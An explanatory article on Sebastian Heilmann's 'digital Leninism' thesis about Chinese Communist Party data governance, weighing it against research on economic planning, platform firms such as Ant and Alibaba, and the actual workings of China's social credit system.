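# Digital Leninism: Sebastian Heilmann's thesis on data and Communist Party rule in China

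## What "digital Leninism" means and where the term came from

Digital Leninism is the German political scientist Sebastian Heilmann's name for the Chinese Communist Party's use of large-scale data to renew its centralised control over state, economy and society. He introduced the term during Xi Jinping's first term as party leader. Heilmann thought information technology was strengthening one-party rule in China, though many people had expected it to undermine that rule, as the Wall Street Journal columnist Andrew Browne (2017) recalled. In Heilmann's view, data technology suits a party built on hierarchy and obedience, and it may let planners succeed where the Soviet Union failed. He also expects people to police themselves once they know the state can always see them, and he expects other governments to want the same tools.

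Heilmann, born in 1965, has been a professor at the University of Trier since 1999. In 2013 he became the founding head of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, which grew into Europe's largest think tank on China. He ran it until 2018, when he returned to Trier. His scholarly reputation rests on his work on the Party's habit of governing by local experiment, in which provinces and cities try out policies and the leadership adopts the successful ones nationwide. In *Mao's Invisible Hand* (2011), he and the Harvard political scientist Elizabeth Perry traced this habit back to the revolution and used it to explain why the Chinese party outlived its counterparts in Eastern Europe. This earlier work found much of the Party's strength in the freedom it left to lower levels of government, whereas his digital Leninism thesis looks for it in the information available to the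 central leadership.

### What makes a party Leninist

The "Leninism" in the term refers to Lenin's ideas about organisation and has little to do with his economics. Lenin held that workers left to themselves would not make a revolution, so a vanguard of committed revolutionaries had to lead them. In *How 'Communist' China has embraced capitalism but remains Leninist at heart*, Huang argues that this doctrine has mattered far more in China than the original theories of Marx and Engels.

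A Leninist party is disciplined and hierarchical, claims the sole right to lead, and places its cells in the state, the economy and society. In China, ministries, universities and large companies have party cells, each of which answers to the committee above it, up to the leadership in Beijing. Under the rule of democratic centralism, members may discuss a question until the leadership has decided it, and then all lower levels must obey. In practice, central control considerably outweighs democratic discussion. The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer (2018), in *Democratic Centralism in the Xi Jinping New Era*, calls democratic centralism the "lynchpin" of Chinese Leninism.

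China is a party-state, which means that party bodies direct the organs of the state. A province has both a governor and a party secretary, and the secretary ranks higher. The Party's reach also extends beyond government offices into neighbourhoods. In ChinaSource's *Digital Leninism*, Joann Pittman, who worked in China for 28 years, describes how the early People's Republic deputised grandmothers to watch their neighbourhoods. They reported who had visitors, which couples were fighting and whether anyone was holding an unauthorised gathering. The authorities still bring out such volunteers, with red armbands, for an Olympics or an important government meeting.

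### How Heilmann arrived at the term

The idea predates the term. In June 2016, *China's Core Executive* (Heilmann and Stepan, 2016), a MERICS volume on leadership under Xi, included a figure on the leadership's plans for total data control. By August of that year, Heilmann's colleague Mirjam Meissner had written the paper "IT-Backed Authoritarianism", which ChinaFile lists among her publications. Its subtitle already contains the core of the thesis, that information technology "enhances central authority and control capacity under Xi Jinping".

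In October 2016, Heilmann was more worried about the costs of central control. Heilmann (2016) argued in *Beijing's Brittle Strength* that Xi had centralised too much. He wrote that the system punished initiative from below, lower officials had become paralysed, and the local experiments of earlier decades had "effectively come to a halt". The article does not use the term digital Leninism, although it would have fit there.

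The earliest use with a firm date comes from the following spring. On 22 March 2017 Heilmann gave a talk at Harvard under the title "Leninism Upgraded", which appears in the USC U.S.-China Institute's *Critical issues Confronting China Series* (2017). In the passage that ChinaSource quotes from it, he described China as building digital Leninism "through new types of business and social regulation". Regulators wanted a "social credit" score for every market participant, he explained, and with it a detailed and regularly updated profile of all companies and citizens. (The social credit system, announced in 2014, is a set of programmes that record and publish whether firms and people meet their legal and financial obligations.)

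An essay for MERICS, "Big Data reshapes China's approach to governance", followed on 2 October 2017. Its summary, which the blog Mike Norman Economics (2017) reposted, begins with two purposes, economic planning and control of society, and presents digital Leninism as a major challenge to both market economies and democracies.

In January 2018 Heilmann published *Red Swan*. The title plays on "black swan", an event that nobody foresaw, and refers to the success of a Communist party that should have failed according to most Western theories. *Facing up to China's state-led tech revolution*, a MERICS article drawn from the book, describes the discipline and obedience of democratic centralism as "a tight fit" with the internet technologies that Chinese firms had developed with state support. Journalists later repeated that sentence. The article uses the label "techno-authoritarianism" rather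 than "digital Leninism". Heilmann does not seem to have treated his own coinage as a technical term he had to use whenever he made the argument.

In the 2018 article, Heilmann also changed his mind, or at least his emphasis. He wrote that two years earlier many China watchers, himself included, had believed Xi's tightening would stifle innovation. He now judged that Xi's approach had so far not done so. He still thought the old openness to experiment was gone, and he called Xi's approach "purely instrumental" compared with Deng Xiaoping's, but he now thought the loss did less harm. If the centre could gather its own information, perhaps it needed the experiments less.

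The last of the four main texts is Heilmann's *The Dangers of Herd Life*, in the January/February 2020 issue of the Berlin Policy Journal. It is the most sweeping and has the fullest definition of digital Leninism.

### The definition, and how it shifted

Heilmann writes in the 2020 essay that digital Leninism takes shape when new digital technologies fuse with "the more traditional control instruments of Communist Party rule".

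The technologies Heilmann lists include software that recognises people by face, voice or gait; cameras in public spaces that analyse what they film; and smartphones, which constantly supply data on where people go, whom they talk to and what they pay for. AI then searches this data for patterns and deviations. People, companies and even official bodies all generate records that the state can use to evaluate them.

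Heilmann is much vaguer about the instruments of party rule. He does not list them in his definition, so readers have to gather them from the rest of the essay: the central leadership, internet administrations at every level of government, the security services, state-run cloud companies, and the duty of platform firms such as Alibaba and Tencent to pass their data to the state. He also writes that ambitious people may rise within the official order as long as they never question it, and he contrasts scoring with the older tools of mass mobilisation and state terror. This vagueness is a weakness because any police state can buy cameras, and the party instruments are what should set digital Leninism apart.

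Heilmann explains what the fusion adds by using the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one overseer could watch many people. He argues that industrial-age states could never achieve this on the scale of a society because their organisations were cumbersome, too many people broke the norms and too much happened out of sight. Digital data removes many of the blind spots. As in the panopticon, people cannot know whether anyone is watching at a given moment, but they know that someone could be, so they obey in advance. Heilmann thinks that in the planners' ideal case such a system would run itself, with almost no need for police.

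This goes well beyond what he had claimed three years before. In 2017 and 2018 he wrote mainly about regulation. The state would collect records on firms and citizens, rate them by whether they kept economic and social rules, and attach consequences, from loan approvals to seats on trains and planes. He told Leng, in *In China, big data is watching you*, that social credit was "a completely new perspective on regulating" the economy and society together. By 2020 he described the state as a "conditioning apparatus" whose incentives and sanctions are meant to work on people until they no longer notice the control. Heilmann sees the old communist dream of a "New Human Being" behind the scores. The later essay still discusses planning, but it focuses more on shaping how people think than on managing the economy.

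The two versions need different evidence. Laws, court records and government databases can largely show whether officials keep lists and impose penalties. Testing whether people internalise control requires evidence of what they believe and why they act as they do. In the 2020 essay, Heilmann supports his comparison of people to a herd by referring to neuroscience and behavioural economics in general, but he cites no study of Chinese citizens. Evidence that the state keeps extensive records would therefore support the earlier claim but would not settle the later one.

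### Neighbouring terms

Other China scholars had attached adjectives to Leninism too. The most similar name, and one easily confused with Heilmann's, comes from Rogier Creemers's *Cyber-Leninism* (2017), a chapter on the political culture of the Chinese internet in a volume on freedom of expression. Creemers's term applies to the online world and the Party's place in it, whereas Heilmann's covers a good deal that has nothing to do with speech, such as a company's tax record or the flow of credit to an industry.

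The term "consultative Leninism" is older than "digital Leninism". Steve Tsang, a political scientist in London, made it the title of a 2009 article, and in *Consolidating Political Governance Strength* he credits it to the American scholar Richard Baum. It describes a party that is obsessed with staying in power and therefore reforms its own governance before the public can demand democracy, keeps the economy growing by whatever means, and works hard to draw out, respond to and direct public opinion. The concept does not depend on digital technology. Tsang later updated it with Olivia Cheung as "Sino-centric consultative Leninism". According to China Focus' *Xi Jinping Thought and Why It Matters*, they hold that Xi has left the system's institutions (its "hardware") largely alone but has transformed the way it operates (its "software"). Tsang and Heilmann agree that the Party is Leninist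 and adaptable, but Tsang emphasizes that it has learned to listen to public opinion, if only to steer it, while Heilmann stresses its growing ability to monitor people.

"Digital authoritarianism" is the general term for any authoritarian government's use of digital technology to watch, censor and steer its population. Mansted (2020), in *Strong Yet Brittle*, applies it to censorship, propaganda and surveillance at home and to the use of the same tools on foreign societies. The term doesn't specify a kind of regime, which makes it less useful for analysis. Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues, in *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, complain that political scientists often lack the analytical tools to grasp what digital technology does to dictatorships. A concept such as Heilmann's could help if it really is narrower.

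Suppose a military government with no mass party buys Chinese cameras, recognition software and a control room. Such purchases were already common in 2020, when Heilmann wrote in the Berlin Policy Journal that at least 18 countries had deployed Chinese surveillance technology. By his definition, the buyer practises digital authoritarianism but not digital Leninism, because it has no party cells in offices and firms for the data to strengthen. But in the same essay he predicts that AI will eventually work without a communist party's organisation, so that China could install its social order abroad without first building a party-state there. This prediction is hard to reconcile with his definition. If the technology can work without a party, "Leninism" describes only where the model came from, and if it can't, China can export the equipment but not the system.

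Mao's party was Leninist but had hardly any technology. It relied on cells, campaigns, neighbourhood informers and paper files. Heilmann himself notes that neither Mao nor Deng had the digital tools that Xi relies on, so the definition excludes Mao's China. The definition is less helpful for cases between paper files and a complete data network, because Heilmann gives no threshold. In 2020 he wrote that digital Leninism was "currently taking shape". Because he was describing a process still under way, the thesis is hard to refute by pointing out that some part of the system is unfinished.

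### How others used it

The term spread quickly around the Party Congress of October 2017. Browne's column credited Heilmann and covered both planning and surveillance, giving more space to planning. It described how regulators would use live corporate data to see where credit and investment were flowing, and algorithms to help them steer the economy and prevent bubbles. Others used the term less carefully. On 17 October the Cornell anthropologist Magnus Fiskesjö recommended Heilmann's essay to a mailing list of China scholars under the subject line *Digital authoritarianism/Leninism* (2017), which treats the two terms as one. Pittman introduced digital Leninism as a name for a "growing high-tech surveillance regime", although the Heilmann quotation directly below is about business regulation. In December the consultancy Trivium China used the phrase to head a newsletter item about social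 credit alone, in *Get ready for Digital Leninism* (2017).

Heilmann was partly responsible for this narrowing. He told Leng that China's system went beyond Orwell's vision because it updated daily and moved with each person, and such a remark was likely to become the focus of coverage.

The economic half of the meaning did survive in some commentary. *The West Reckons With Beijing's Neocommunism*, a Wall Street Journal article excerpted on the site of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, offers "neocommunism or digital Leninism" as names for a communist state that has adopted markets and can monitor economic activity on a scale Lenin could not. Andrew Gilholm of the consultancy Control Risks made a similar point to the Financial Times, in remarks quoted in Democracy Digest's *China and Big Tech*. He said the attraction for Beijing is "not only about the big brother stuff",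 because data could also curb local corruption without elections and increase competition without privatisation.

Heilmann seems to have neither revised nor defended the term since 2020. In his essay of that year, he expressed some reservations, calling the technical systems behind digital Leninism "highly vulnerable" and doubting that the planners could impose conformity without resistance. His research has since turned to geopolitics and trade. In October 2025, Heilmann (2025) argued in *Beschleunigter hegemonialer Übergang* ("Accelerated hegemonic transition") that China could become the dominant world power by the end of the decade. He cited its factories, infrastructure, clean energy, science and armed forces, and the digital platforms and AI applications it sells to the Global South. He did not mention surveillance, social credit or digital Leninism.

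## Why data technology might suit a Leninist party and its planners

When the Soviet Union fell, many people in the West concluded that free-market democracies would keep winning, partly because they were better at inventing things. In his 2018 article for MERICS, Heilmann tries to explain with his "red swan" argument why China did not fit this pattern. American internet companies grew out of fierce market competition. Baidu, Tencent and Didi are private companies too, but Heilmann credits much of their growth to state officials who drafted long-term technology plans and backed them. The Party could leave local governments room to experiment as long as cheap manufacturing kept growth high. When manufacturing could no longer do that, China needed its own inventions. The standard Western advice at that point would have been to allow more freedom, but Xi tightened control.

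### Discipline and centralised data

Heilmann gives a political and a legal reason why the tightening may work. He thinks large-scale data processing could give an edge to a state that carries out policy from the top down, presumably because leaders can better see what to order and whether anyone has done it. He also points out that China's government, technology companies, financiers and consumers all either push for centralised data collection or let it happen, while democracies have to deal with privacy, transparency and competition law first. He writes only that this "may turn out" to be a systemic advantage.

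The legal reason has little to do with Leninism, since any government with weak privacy law would have the same advantage. The "tight fit" between party and technology therefore depends on the political reason. In support of that reason, the 2018 article gives examples of technologies, such as traffic management and online payment, but no case in which party discipline made one of them work better.

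Another argument for the fit starts from the Party's beliefs. Papagianneas (2023), in *Smart Governance in China's Political-Legal System*, traces the enthusiasm for automation to two ideas in Chinese Marxism: that people are malleable and can learn anything under the right conditions, and that society follows objective laws that good measurement can uncover. A decision counts as "scientific" if it rests on precise facts, and the Party's job is to collect those facts from the masses and turn them into policy. To someone with these beliefs, an algorithm looks like a better version of what the Party already does. Cui Yadong, a former president of Shanghai's high court, claimed in 2019 that AI would turn justice into a real science.

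To find out how common such ideas are, Papagianneas searched China's main database of journals for "smart governance", the policy term for running administration, courts and policing with data and automated systems. The search returned just over 300 articles from 2014 to 2021. He kept those with more than 250 downloads, screened them by title and abstract, and coded the remaining 120 by theme. Most assumed that smart technology improves government. Several described human decisions as arbitrary and impulsive, and data analysis as accurate and objective. One envisioned a "smart governance center" that would collect information and issue directives with almost no human involvement. Many also promised "democratisation", meaning that more information would flow from the public to the government, but only four of the 120 mentioned self-governance.

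This is decent evidence of how Chinese academics write about the subject, but weak evidence of how the state works. Papagianneas explains that scholars in China often present their own proposals in official slogans for authority and protection. An author who writes that smart governance unites government departments may be urging the government to unite them. The sample also includes only authors who chose to use the official term, and Papagianneas picked his themes partly because they matched the theory he had already set out. Faith in numbers is not peculiar to Leninists either. Papagianneas describes it as a worldwide trend that is strongest where people trust each other little and superiors cannot easily check on subordinates. Those conditions fit the Chinese bureaucracy well enough to explain its faith in numbers without Marxism.

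The critics in his sample are better evidence of what happened in practice because they had less reason to flatter the policy. Some complained that departments used only data they had generated themselves and did not share it with others of equal rank. Others warned that local governments were building separate systems to their own standards, so digitisation might fragment the state further. If they are right, party discipline had not even got departments to share data, which the advantage Heilmann describes depends on.

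In *Retrofitting Leninism* (2021), the political scientist Dimitar Gueorguiev argues that data technology suits a Leninist party because it helps the party manage public participation. In his account, which Papagianneas uses as a framework, Leninism combines control with "controlled inclusion". The Party invites complaints, petitions, tips and answers to consultations, but decides what to do with them. Suppose a factory poisons a river and the county government hides it. If villagers complain online, the leadership can check on the county in a way it otherwise couldn't. Digital platforms make such complaints easier to send and sort, so they strengthen an old Leninist practice while the Party still decides how to respond.

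Gueorguiev thus supports Heilmann's conclusion but adds a condition that Heilmann leaves out. Inclusion helps control, but too much control discourages people from taking part. The data a Leninist party most needs may be data that people have to volunteer. A villager who expects punishment for complaining will keep quiet, and the leadership will then know less about the river than before.

### Can data repair planning?

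Heilmann's claim about the economy is bolder. He wrote in the Berlin Policy Journal that AI would bring "centralized planning, control, and programming of economy and society" within reach, after communists had failed at it throughout the twentieth century. He thinks AI is particularly good at working out the best result for a whole population. Browne's 2017 column described a more modest kind of planning, with regulators watching where credit went and steering it. Running a whole economy is a very different task, and economists have argued for a century over whether anyone can do it.

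Wang and Li (2017), in *Big Data, Platform Economy and Market Competition*, review the debate over whether socialist planners can do without markets, then try to settle it. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises objected that without markets there are no prices, and that without prices nobody can calculate what to produce. The American economist Fred Taylor suggested in 1928 that a socialist state could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of whatever ran short. Lionel Robbins objected that this would take millions of figures and equations, and that the figures would keep changing while the planners calculated. The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in 1936 that competitive markets also find their prices by trial and error, and that a central planning board could set and adjust prices in the same way. Friedrich Hayek made the more fundamental objection that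 the knowledge planners need is scattered among countless people, and that much of it is tacit, consisting of habits and local know-how that nobody has written down.

Suppose a planner has 100 tonnes of flour a month for two towns and, going by past sales, sends 50 to each. This month a festival raises the first town's needs to 70 tonnes, while the second needs only 30 because many people have left for seasonal work. There is enough flour in total, but the first town runs 20 tonnes short and the second has 20 left over. In a market, bakers in the first town would offer a higher price, and merchants would bring flour there without having to know about the festival. The planner can imitate this by correcting shortages as they appear. But if reports take a month, the planner sends 70 tonnes to the first town and 30 to the second after the festival is over, when each needs 50 again, and the second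 town runs 20 tonnes short.

Live sales data would remove the delay, and modern computers can handle the calculations that worried Robbins. Neither does as much to answer Hayek's objection. A baker in the first town may know that she could stretch her wheat with rye if wheat became expensive enough, but no record of this exists because she has never done it. She may not even think of it until the price rises. Sales data show what people bought at the prices they faced. Planners would find it harder to learn what people would do at other prices, or which products they would buy that haven't been invented yet.

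Wang and Li, two economists in Sichuan, think big data can uncover much of this hidden knowledge. Online shops already use customers' purchases, searches and travel to predict what they want, and can serve unusual tastes that mass production does not. But Wang and Li do not believe computing power is enough, so they also want new institutions and propose an economy that is "market-based, plan-driven".

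The state would found or control three internet platforms, for data, online trade and finance, which would own shares in one another. Private investors could hold small stakes but would have no say in decisions. Firms would make specialised goods to order. For mass-market goods, the platforms would forecast demand from people's shopping, travel and income records, and publish monthly, quarterly and annual "production guidance catalogs". State and private firms would consult these catalogues and compete for customers. In the flour example, the platform would use travel bookings to anticipate the festival and advise mills to send more flour to the first town, but would not own or command the mills.

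Wang and Li's model is a state-owned airport. The aviation authorities allot take-off and landing times by binding plan, airlines under every kind of ownership compete for passengers, and advance bookings show the airlines what to offer. The comparison makes the scheme look practical but also ordinary, since many capitalist countries have public airports with allotted runway times. A runway is also a single bottleneck that somebody has to ration, whereas flour, shoes and software have no such bottleneck. Wang and Li concede to their opponents that people's dealings online create new tacit knowledge even as the data capture some of the old, and they call the market economy "by far the most innovative economic system".

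Jack Ma, the founder of the online trading company Alibaba, was a famous supporter of the idea. In November 2016 he predicted that the planned economy would grow over the next three decades, because plentiful data might let people find the market's invisible hand. It is unclear how literally he meant this. The Elcano Royal Institute's *100 years after the Russian Revolution* describes him as hoping that AI would give "a real-time understanding of the world" and so make markets much smarter, but not as openly defending central planning. Alibaba held an enormous store of shopping data, so Ma had good reason to tell the Party that such data were the future of planning.

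According to the Elcano Royal Institute, John Thornhill of the Financial Times doubted that collecting data would ensure their sensible use, citing many failed government IT projects. He also questioned how innovative an economy run this way could be. The institute replies that nobody can now say China does not innovate. That is true, but it does not answer Thornhill's question. Chinese innovation has come largely from companies competing with one another, and he was asking what would happen if planners took over more of their decisions.

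Some evidence from inside the Chinese state bears on his doubt about using data. China began setting up big data bureaus in 2015, and by October 2018, 79 cities had one. *The big data bureau*, a chapter Lin and Wang wrote with the political scientist Wen-Hsuan Tsai for his 2026 book, draws on interviews with 14 officials in Hangzhou, Fuzhou, Wuxi and Quanzhou between September 2020 and January 2021. The bureaus exist because Chinese departments hoard information. Most departments answer both to the same kind of department one level up and to the government at their own level, and they may not want to share data with either. An environmental bureau may therefore fine a company that the market regulator rates as excellent.

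A bureau deals with this by requiring every city department to upload its data to a main platform. If the city's leaders approve, a department can download the data it needs for a particular task to its own smaller platform, but it must upload any new data it collects to the main one. During the pandemic, cities used such platforms to assess small companies that wanted loans but had no property to offer as security. Banks could check whether a company had paid its taxes, utility bills and insurance contributions, and by January 2021 the scheme had reached 382 cities. Hangzhou put its business subsidies on a single website, which cut the time for checking applications from weeks or months to minutes. By July 2020 the site listed 152 subsidy schemes and had paid out 2.1 billion yuan.

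Lin and Wang conclude that the bureaus have solved the hoarding problem "to a certain extent" and that the technology helps to consolidate the regime. This supports Heilmann's thesis and suggests that some of the more pessimistic articles in Papagianneas's sample underrated what a determined city government could do. But the interviewees worked for the bureaus and planning commissions that ran these systems, all four cities are in the prosperous east, and a pandemic gives departments an unusually strong reason to cooperate. The data are also held at city level, under the mayor, and provincial bureaus depend on what the cities send them, so the central government may not get all the information that a city like Hangzhou has. The bureaus did speed up loans and subsidies, but none of the tasks in the study involved deciding what the economy should produce.

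Since then the leadership has tried to organise data nationally. In 2023 it created the National Data Administration under the country's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission. Its programme for 2024 to 2026 encourages companies and public agencies in twelve fields, from farming to finance, to share, trade and use data. In *Digital Power*, Hillman and Ji (2025) describe a leadership pushing digitalisation through the whole economic system and building the world's most extensive set of data rules. Planners also direct investment. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China*, the political scientist Ting Luo said that state funds now pick winners in AI much as they picked internet companies a decade ago. This is industrial policy with better information, and is very different from a Lange-style board that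 sets prices. It is closer to Wang and Li's scheme, except that the large commercial platforms are still privately owned.

### Platform firms as junior herdsmen

Because private companies hold so much of the data, Heilmann's thesis depends on their obedience. In his 2020 essay for the Berlin Policy Journal, he compares society to a herd, with the party leader and the central leadership as its wise herdsmen. Alibaba, Tencent and the equipment maker Huawei are "junior herdsmen". They are quite free to seek new grazing grounds, meaning markets, but must hand over unlimited quantities of data. Internet regulators, security services and state-run cloud companies are the herding dogs, which "bite quickly and hard" when someone disobeys. Heilmann's model junior herdsman is Jack Ma, a party member whom he calls "a loyal idol for the digital age".

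Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo think this kind of picture overestimates the state. In "The Digital Dilemma" (2025), the opening chapter of their book *Governing Digital China*, they call the system "popular corporatism". The state, the platform firms and the users all influence one another, though the state remains the most powerful. Officials want a thriving digital economy but do not know how to build one, so government bodies buy advice, infrastructure and publicity from the large platforms and come to depend on them. The firms in turn depend on their users, who mostly prefer less censorship and more privacy and may post less or go elsewhere if a platform becomes too oppressive. Stockmann and Luo call this limit the users' "bottom line". They argue that it leads large firms to tend to censor less than others and put up more resistance to sharing user data with the state.

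The researchers interviewed project managers at major technology firms and collected government procurement notices that named Tencent, Sina, Alibaba or Baidu as the only qualified bidder. A buyer with only one possible supplier has little power to dictate terms. To study users, they relied on two national face-to-face surveys from 2008 and 2018, with response rates of 72 and 67 percent. They sampled by geographical location, so the surveys included migrant workers, whom most Chinese surveys miss. In the 2018 survey, users who found social media more open tended to trust the central government more, which may help explain why the state might tolerate some disobedience. The link could run the other way, though, because people who trust the government may be less likely to notice its censors.

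The evidence on data sharing is less direct. Stockmann and Luo acknowledge that they could not see which user data the platforms analysed or hear what officials and executives told each other, so they infer resistance from incentives, interviews and outcomes. Users' power to leave is also limited. Stockmann told Hendrix that 99 percent of Chinese internet users are on WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, and she and Luo find in the book that worries about privacy fade when a platform offers enough benefits. Most of the fieldwork predates the pandemic, so their account may describe the Hu years and Xi's first term better than the present. Stockmann said that nobody could repeat such a survey in China today.

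Heilmann's position is closer to Stockmann and Luo's than their language suggests. His "junior herdsmen" have considerable freedom, and Stockmann and Luo accept that the state can impose its will on firms when it chooses to. They disagree about what usually happens when an official asks for data that a company would rather not give.

Jack Ma's own story is the best-known test. In October 2020, about nine months after Heilmann's essay appeared, Ma gave a speech in Shanghai that criticised China's financial regulators and accused the country's banks of thinking like pawnshops by lending only against collateral. His financial company Ant, which runs the payment app Alipay, was about to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong for about $34 billion, more than any company had raised in a first listing. Regulators summoned him on 2 November. The next day, two days before trading was due to begin,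 the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, and Ant postponed the Hong Kong half. Regulators then made Ant restructure, and in April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. Ma largely disappeared from public life and gave up control of Ant in 2023.

This episode can be read as support for Heilmann's thesis, with the authorities enforcing the party's control over technology entrepreneurs. Ma, the richest and most admired of these junior partners, questioned the hierarchy, and the authorities acted against him within days. Whatever bargaining power Ant had from its technology, data and hundreds of millions of users did not protect it. Ma's partial return to favour after he was chastened also fits this reading. In February 2025 he sat in the front row when Xi met private entrepreneurs in Beijing.

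But Jack Ma, whom Heilmann had called loyal, attacked the regulators in public, and the state had to stop Ant's record share sale to bring him into line. That suggests routine control had failed. Ant had spent years building a vast lending business under looser rules than banks faced, which is hard to reconcile with close supervision. Concern about financial risk could also explain the state's intervention. Ant kept only about 2 percent of the loans it arranged on its own books and left most of the risk to banks. A financial regulator in a democracy might well have stepped in too, though probably earlier and less dramatically.

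Part of the difficulty is that the metaphor fits almost any outcome. If a company obeys, it is acting as a junior herdsman, and if it rebels and the state punishes it, the punishment is the work of the dogs. Only a company that refused and got away with it would count against Heilmann, and such refusals naturally happen out of public view. Stockmann and Luo's claim that large firms hold back user data therefore challenges him more seriously than the Ant affair does, even though their evidence is indirect.

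Ma had complained that banks demanded collateral because they did not know their customers, and Ant had grown by judging borrowers on their payment records instead. In the months around his speech, city governments were using tax and utility records to tackle the same problem for small companies through the city loan scheme. If the state can collect enough data itself, it will have less need to ask private companies such as Ant for theirs.

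## The social credit system as the main example

The social credit system is the best-known Chinese attempt to pool official records. Heilmann relies on it for his boldest claim about society, that constant scoring makes people conform until they police themselves. He told Leng of the South China Morning Post that the system went beyond Orwell, calling it "more serious than anything we have seen in literature" and "a perfect kind of control mechanism".

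By 2020 Heilmann found even Big Brother an inadequate metaphor. His Berlin Policy Journal essay described a "self-operating surveillance system" in which people who broke the rules would lose their trustworthiness ranking, and the people around them would shut them out without any official having to act.

For the social credit system to make people adjust their behavior, its ratings would have to cover everyday conduct and carry over from one part of life to another. Losing points would have to have serious consequences, and people would have to know about the ratings.

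### What was built

The social credit system grew out of a banking problem in the early 1990s, when many rural people and small firms had no financial history and banks could not tell whom to lend to. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a MERICS study by Katja Drinhausen and Vincent Brussee, describes how officials expanded the project after 2011 to solve all kinds of social problems. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan that ran to 2020. Its stated aim, quoted in Timo Daum's *China's Social Credit System*, was to raise "the sincerity and quality of the entire nation". By 2021, 47 institutions were involved in the system, which had become a collection of programmes with little in common but the name.

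The oldest part of the social credit system is financial. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, records people's debts and obligations for lenders to consult. The bank gives no overall score, as the Yale legal scholar Jeremy Daum explains in China Law & Policy's *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?* (2018).

Blacklists are the part of the social credit system with serious consequences. Courts and regulators each keep their own, for problems such as unpaid judgments, unsafe food and pollution, along with "red lists" for good conduct. Agencies had always punished offenders in their own field. Under social credit, they also signed agreements to penalise people and firms on one another's lists. If the food regulator blacklists a company for selling tainted products, the company may have trouble getting permission to trade securities.

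Most of the system concerns companies. Each one has a single identity number, under which officials file its permits, penalties, irregularities and list entries. An owner whose firm was caught selling unsafe food could once register a new firm and carry on, but the record is now linked to the people who ran the old one. There is no single score for companies either, though some regulators grade the firms they supervise. Customs, for example, has sorted importers and exporters under a revised five-tier scheme since April 2026, according to Zhou in *China Customs Compliance Alert*.

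City pilots came closest to what Heilmann feared. Rongcheng, on the coast of Shandong, started each resident at 1,000 points and added or subtracted points for conduct. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that residents lost 50 points for spreading harmful information online and gained 40 for winning a national sports or cultural competition. One resident lost 950 points in three weeks for repeatedly circulating letters about a medical dispute. The penalty seems clearly to have been punishment for complaining.

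Few pilots went as far as Rongcheng's. Weihai, the larger city that administers Rongcheng, left jaywalking and running red lights out of its own scoring. Suzhou planned to deduct points from heavy video gamers but never did. Other cities ran schemes more like airline loyalty programmes, with small rewards and no penalty for a low score. About 15 percent of residents activated an account in Hangzhou, 5 percent in Xiamen and 1.5 percent in Wuhu, and fewer used it regularly. The central authorities eventually banned punishments for low scores, and cities either dropped the pilots that tried to steer behaviour beyond what the law required or made them voluntary.

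Sesame Credit, which many foreigners mistook for the whole social credit system, belongs to Ant. It gives Alipay users a score between 350 and 950, and a good score can exempt them from paying a deposit. The government at first wanted technology companies to take part in the official system, but later excluded them because it feared side effects and a backlash. Daum adds that Sesame Credit predicted loan repayment poorly, partly because it rewarded people for spending money on Ant's products.

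### How a debtor gets on and off the list

Say a shop owner owes a supplier 80,000 yuan. A court orders him to pay, and he ignores the order. The supplier goes back to the court, whose enforcement division looks for money or property it can seize. If the judges conclude that he could pay but won't, they put him on the list of judgment defaulters. People who have no money are not supposed to be listed, although some have found it hard to learn why they are on the list or how to appeal.

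The court then publishes his name in a searchable database and shares his identity number with other agencies. When he tries to book a flight or a seat on one of the fastest trains, the booking system finds the number on the list and refuses the sale. He also can't send his children to an expensive private school. Once he pays, the court must delete the entry within three working days, and he can then fly again.

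None of this needs AI. Judges decide whether the debt is valid and whether the debtor can pay. The booking system only checks one number against a list, which computers could do decades ago. It does need a unique number for every citizen and a rule that nobody travels without giving it. The list is long, but its length doesn't make the check any more complex. Courts added more than 220,000 people in September 2018, by Daum's recollection. By November 2019, when the billionaire's son Wang Sicong lost his right to fly first class over an unpaid debt, some 23 million people had suffered similar penalties, according to Groot in *Schemes, Dreams and Nightmares*.

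Only peripheral parts of the system use more advanced technology. Groot describes places where public screens show debtors' faces when they are nearby, which requires some way of locating or recognising them. This is closer to what Heilmann describes, because it enlists the debtors' neighbours in enforcement.

The shop owner pays so that he can take the train, and the pressure ends when he has paid. Someone who never flies has much less to lose. Daum said in 2018 that it would make "a great study" to find out whether the list gets more judgments paid, so even this simple kind of deterrence was far from proven.

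### How much the system sees

Daum's main objection rests on the legal texts, many of which he has translated. He finds no score in the 2014 plan or in any other high-level document. In *Untrustworthy*, he argues that the system mostly consolidates records the government already had, such as fines, permits and licences, and barely expands what the government collects. Even in cities with points, people generally lose them for breaking a law, and the legal penalty, such as a criminal conviction for drunk driving, hurts far more than the lost points. *Far From a Panopticon, Social Credit Focuses on Legal Violations* (Daum, 2021) calls the structure "more of a bureaucratic interface" for existing law.

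Legal texts show what officials are meant to do, but officials in China often do something else. The MERICS study is more useful for seeing what happens in practice. Drinhausen and Brussee built a database of 1,456 national and provincial documents and about 1,000 from cities, and also counted blacklist entries in the 28 cities the government had chosen as models. Just over 700,000 people and companies were on the lists, equal to about 0.5 percent of the cities' combined population. Between 70 and 90 percent of the entries concerned court debts. Most residents had no direct contact with the penalties.

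Data sharing was also poor. Only 10 to 25 percent of the records in various regulators' blacklist databases reached the central one. Some cities occasionally uploaded spreadsheets, or even pictures of them. Model cities each reported having a billion or more pieces of information, but Drinhausen and Brussee found at most one or two per resident that had anything to do with credit. They call social credit the "least digitised" of China's technology-driven monitoring schemes. A rating that "constantly moves with you", as Heilmann put it to Leng, would need much better data infrastructure.

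Brussee, in *China's digital paradox*, gives a political explanation for social credit's troubles. Local governments have long used information Beijing lacks as leverage. A central system that gives the leadership access to their raw data also lets it monitor them, so they have good reason to delay. He thinks projects spread fastest when the leadership sees a threat to the regime and only a few departments have to cooperate. Social credit involves nearly every department, and its purposes are mostly routine. If Brussee is right, its troubles are weak evidence about how well a narrower police system would work.

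This must have been awkward for Heilmann, who had founded MERICS. An earlier MERICS paper, published while he still headed the institute, described a system designed to "monitor and rate citizens and companies", according to ChinaFile's summary. The two accounts differ partly because the pilots were bolder in 2017 than in 2021. But the plan never included the national score that Heilmann's argument depends on.

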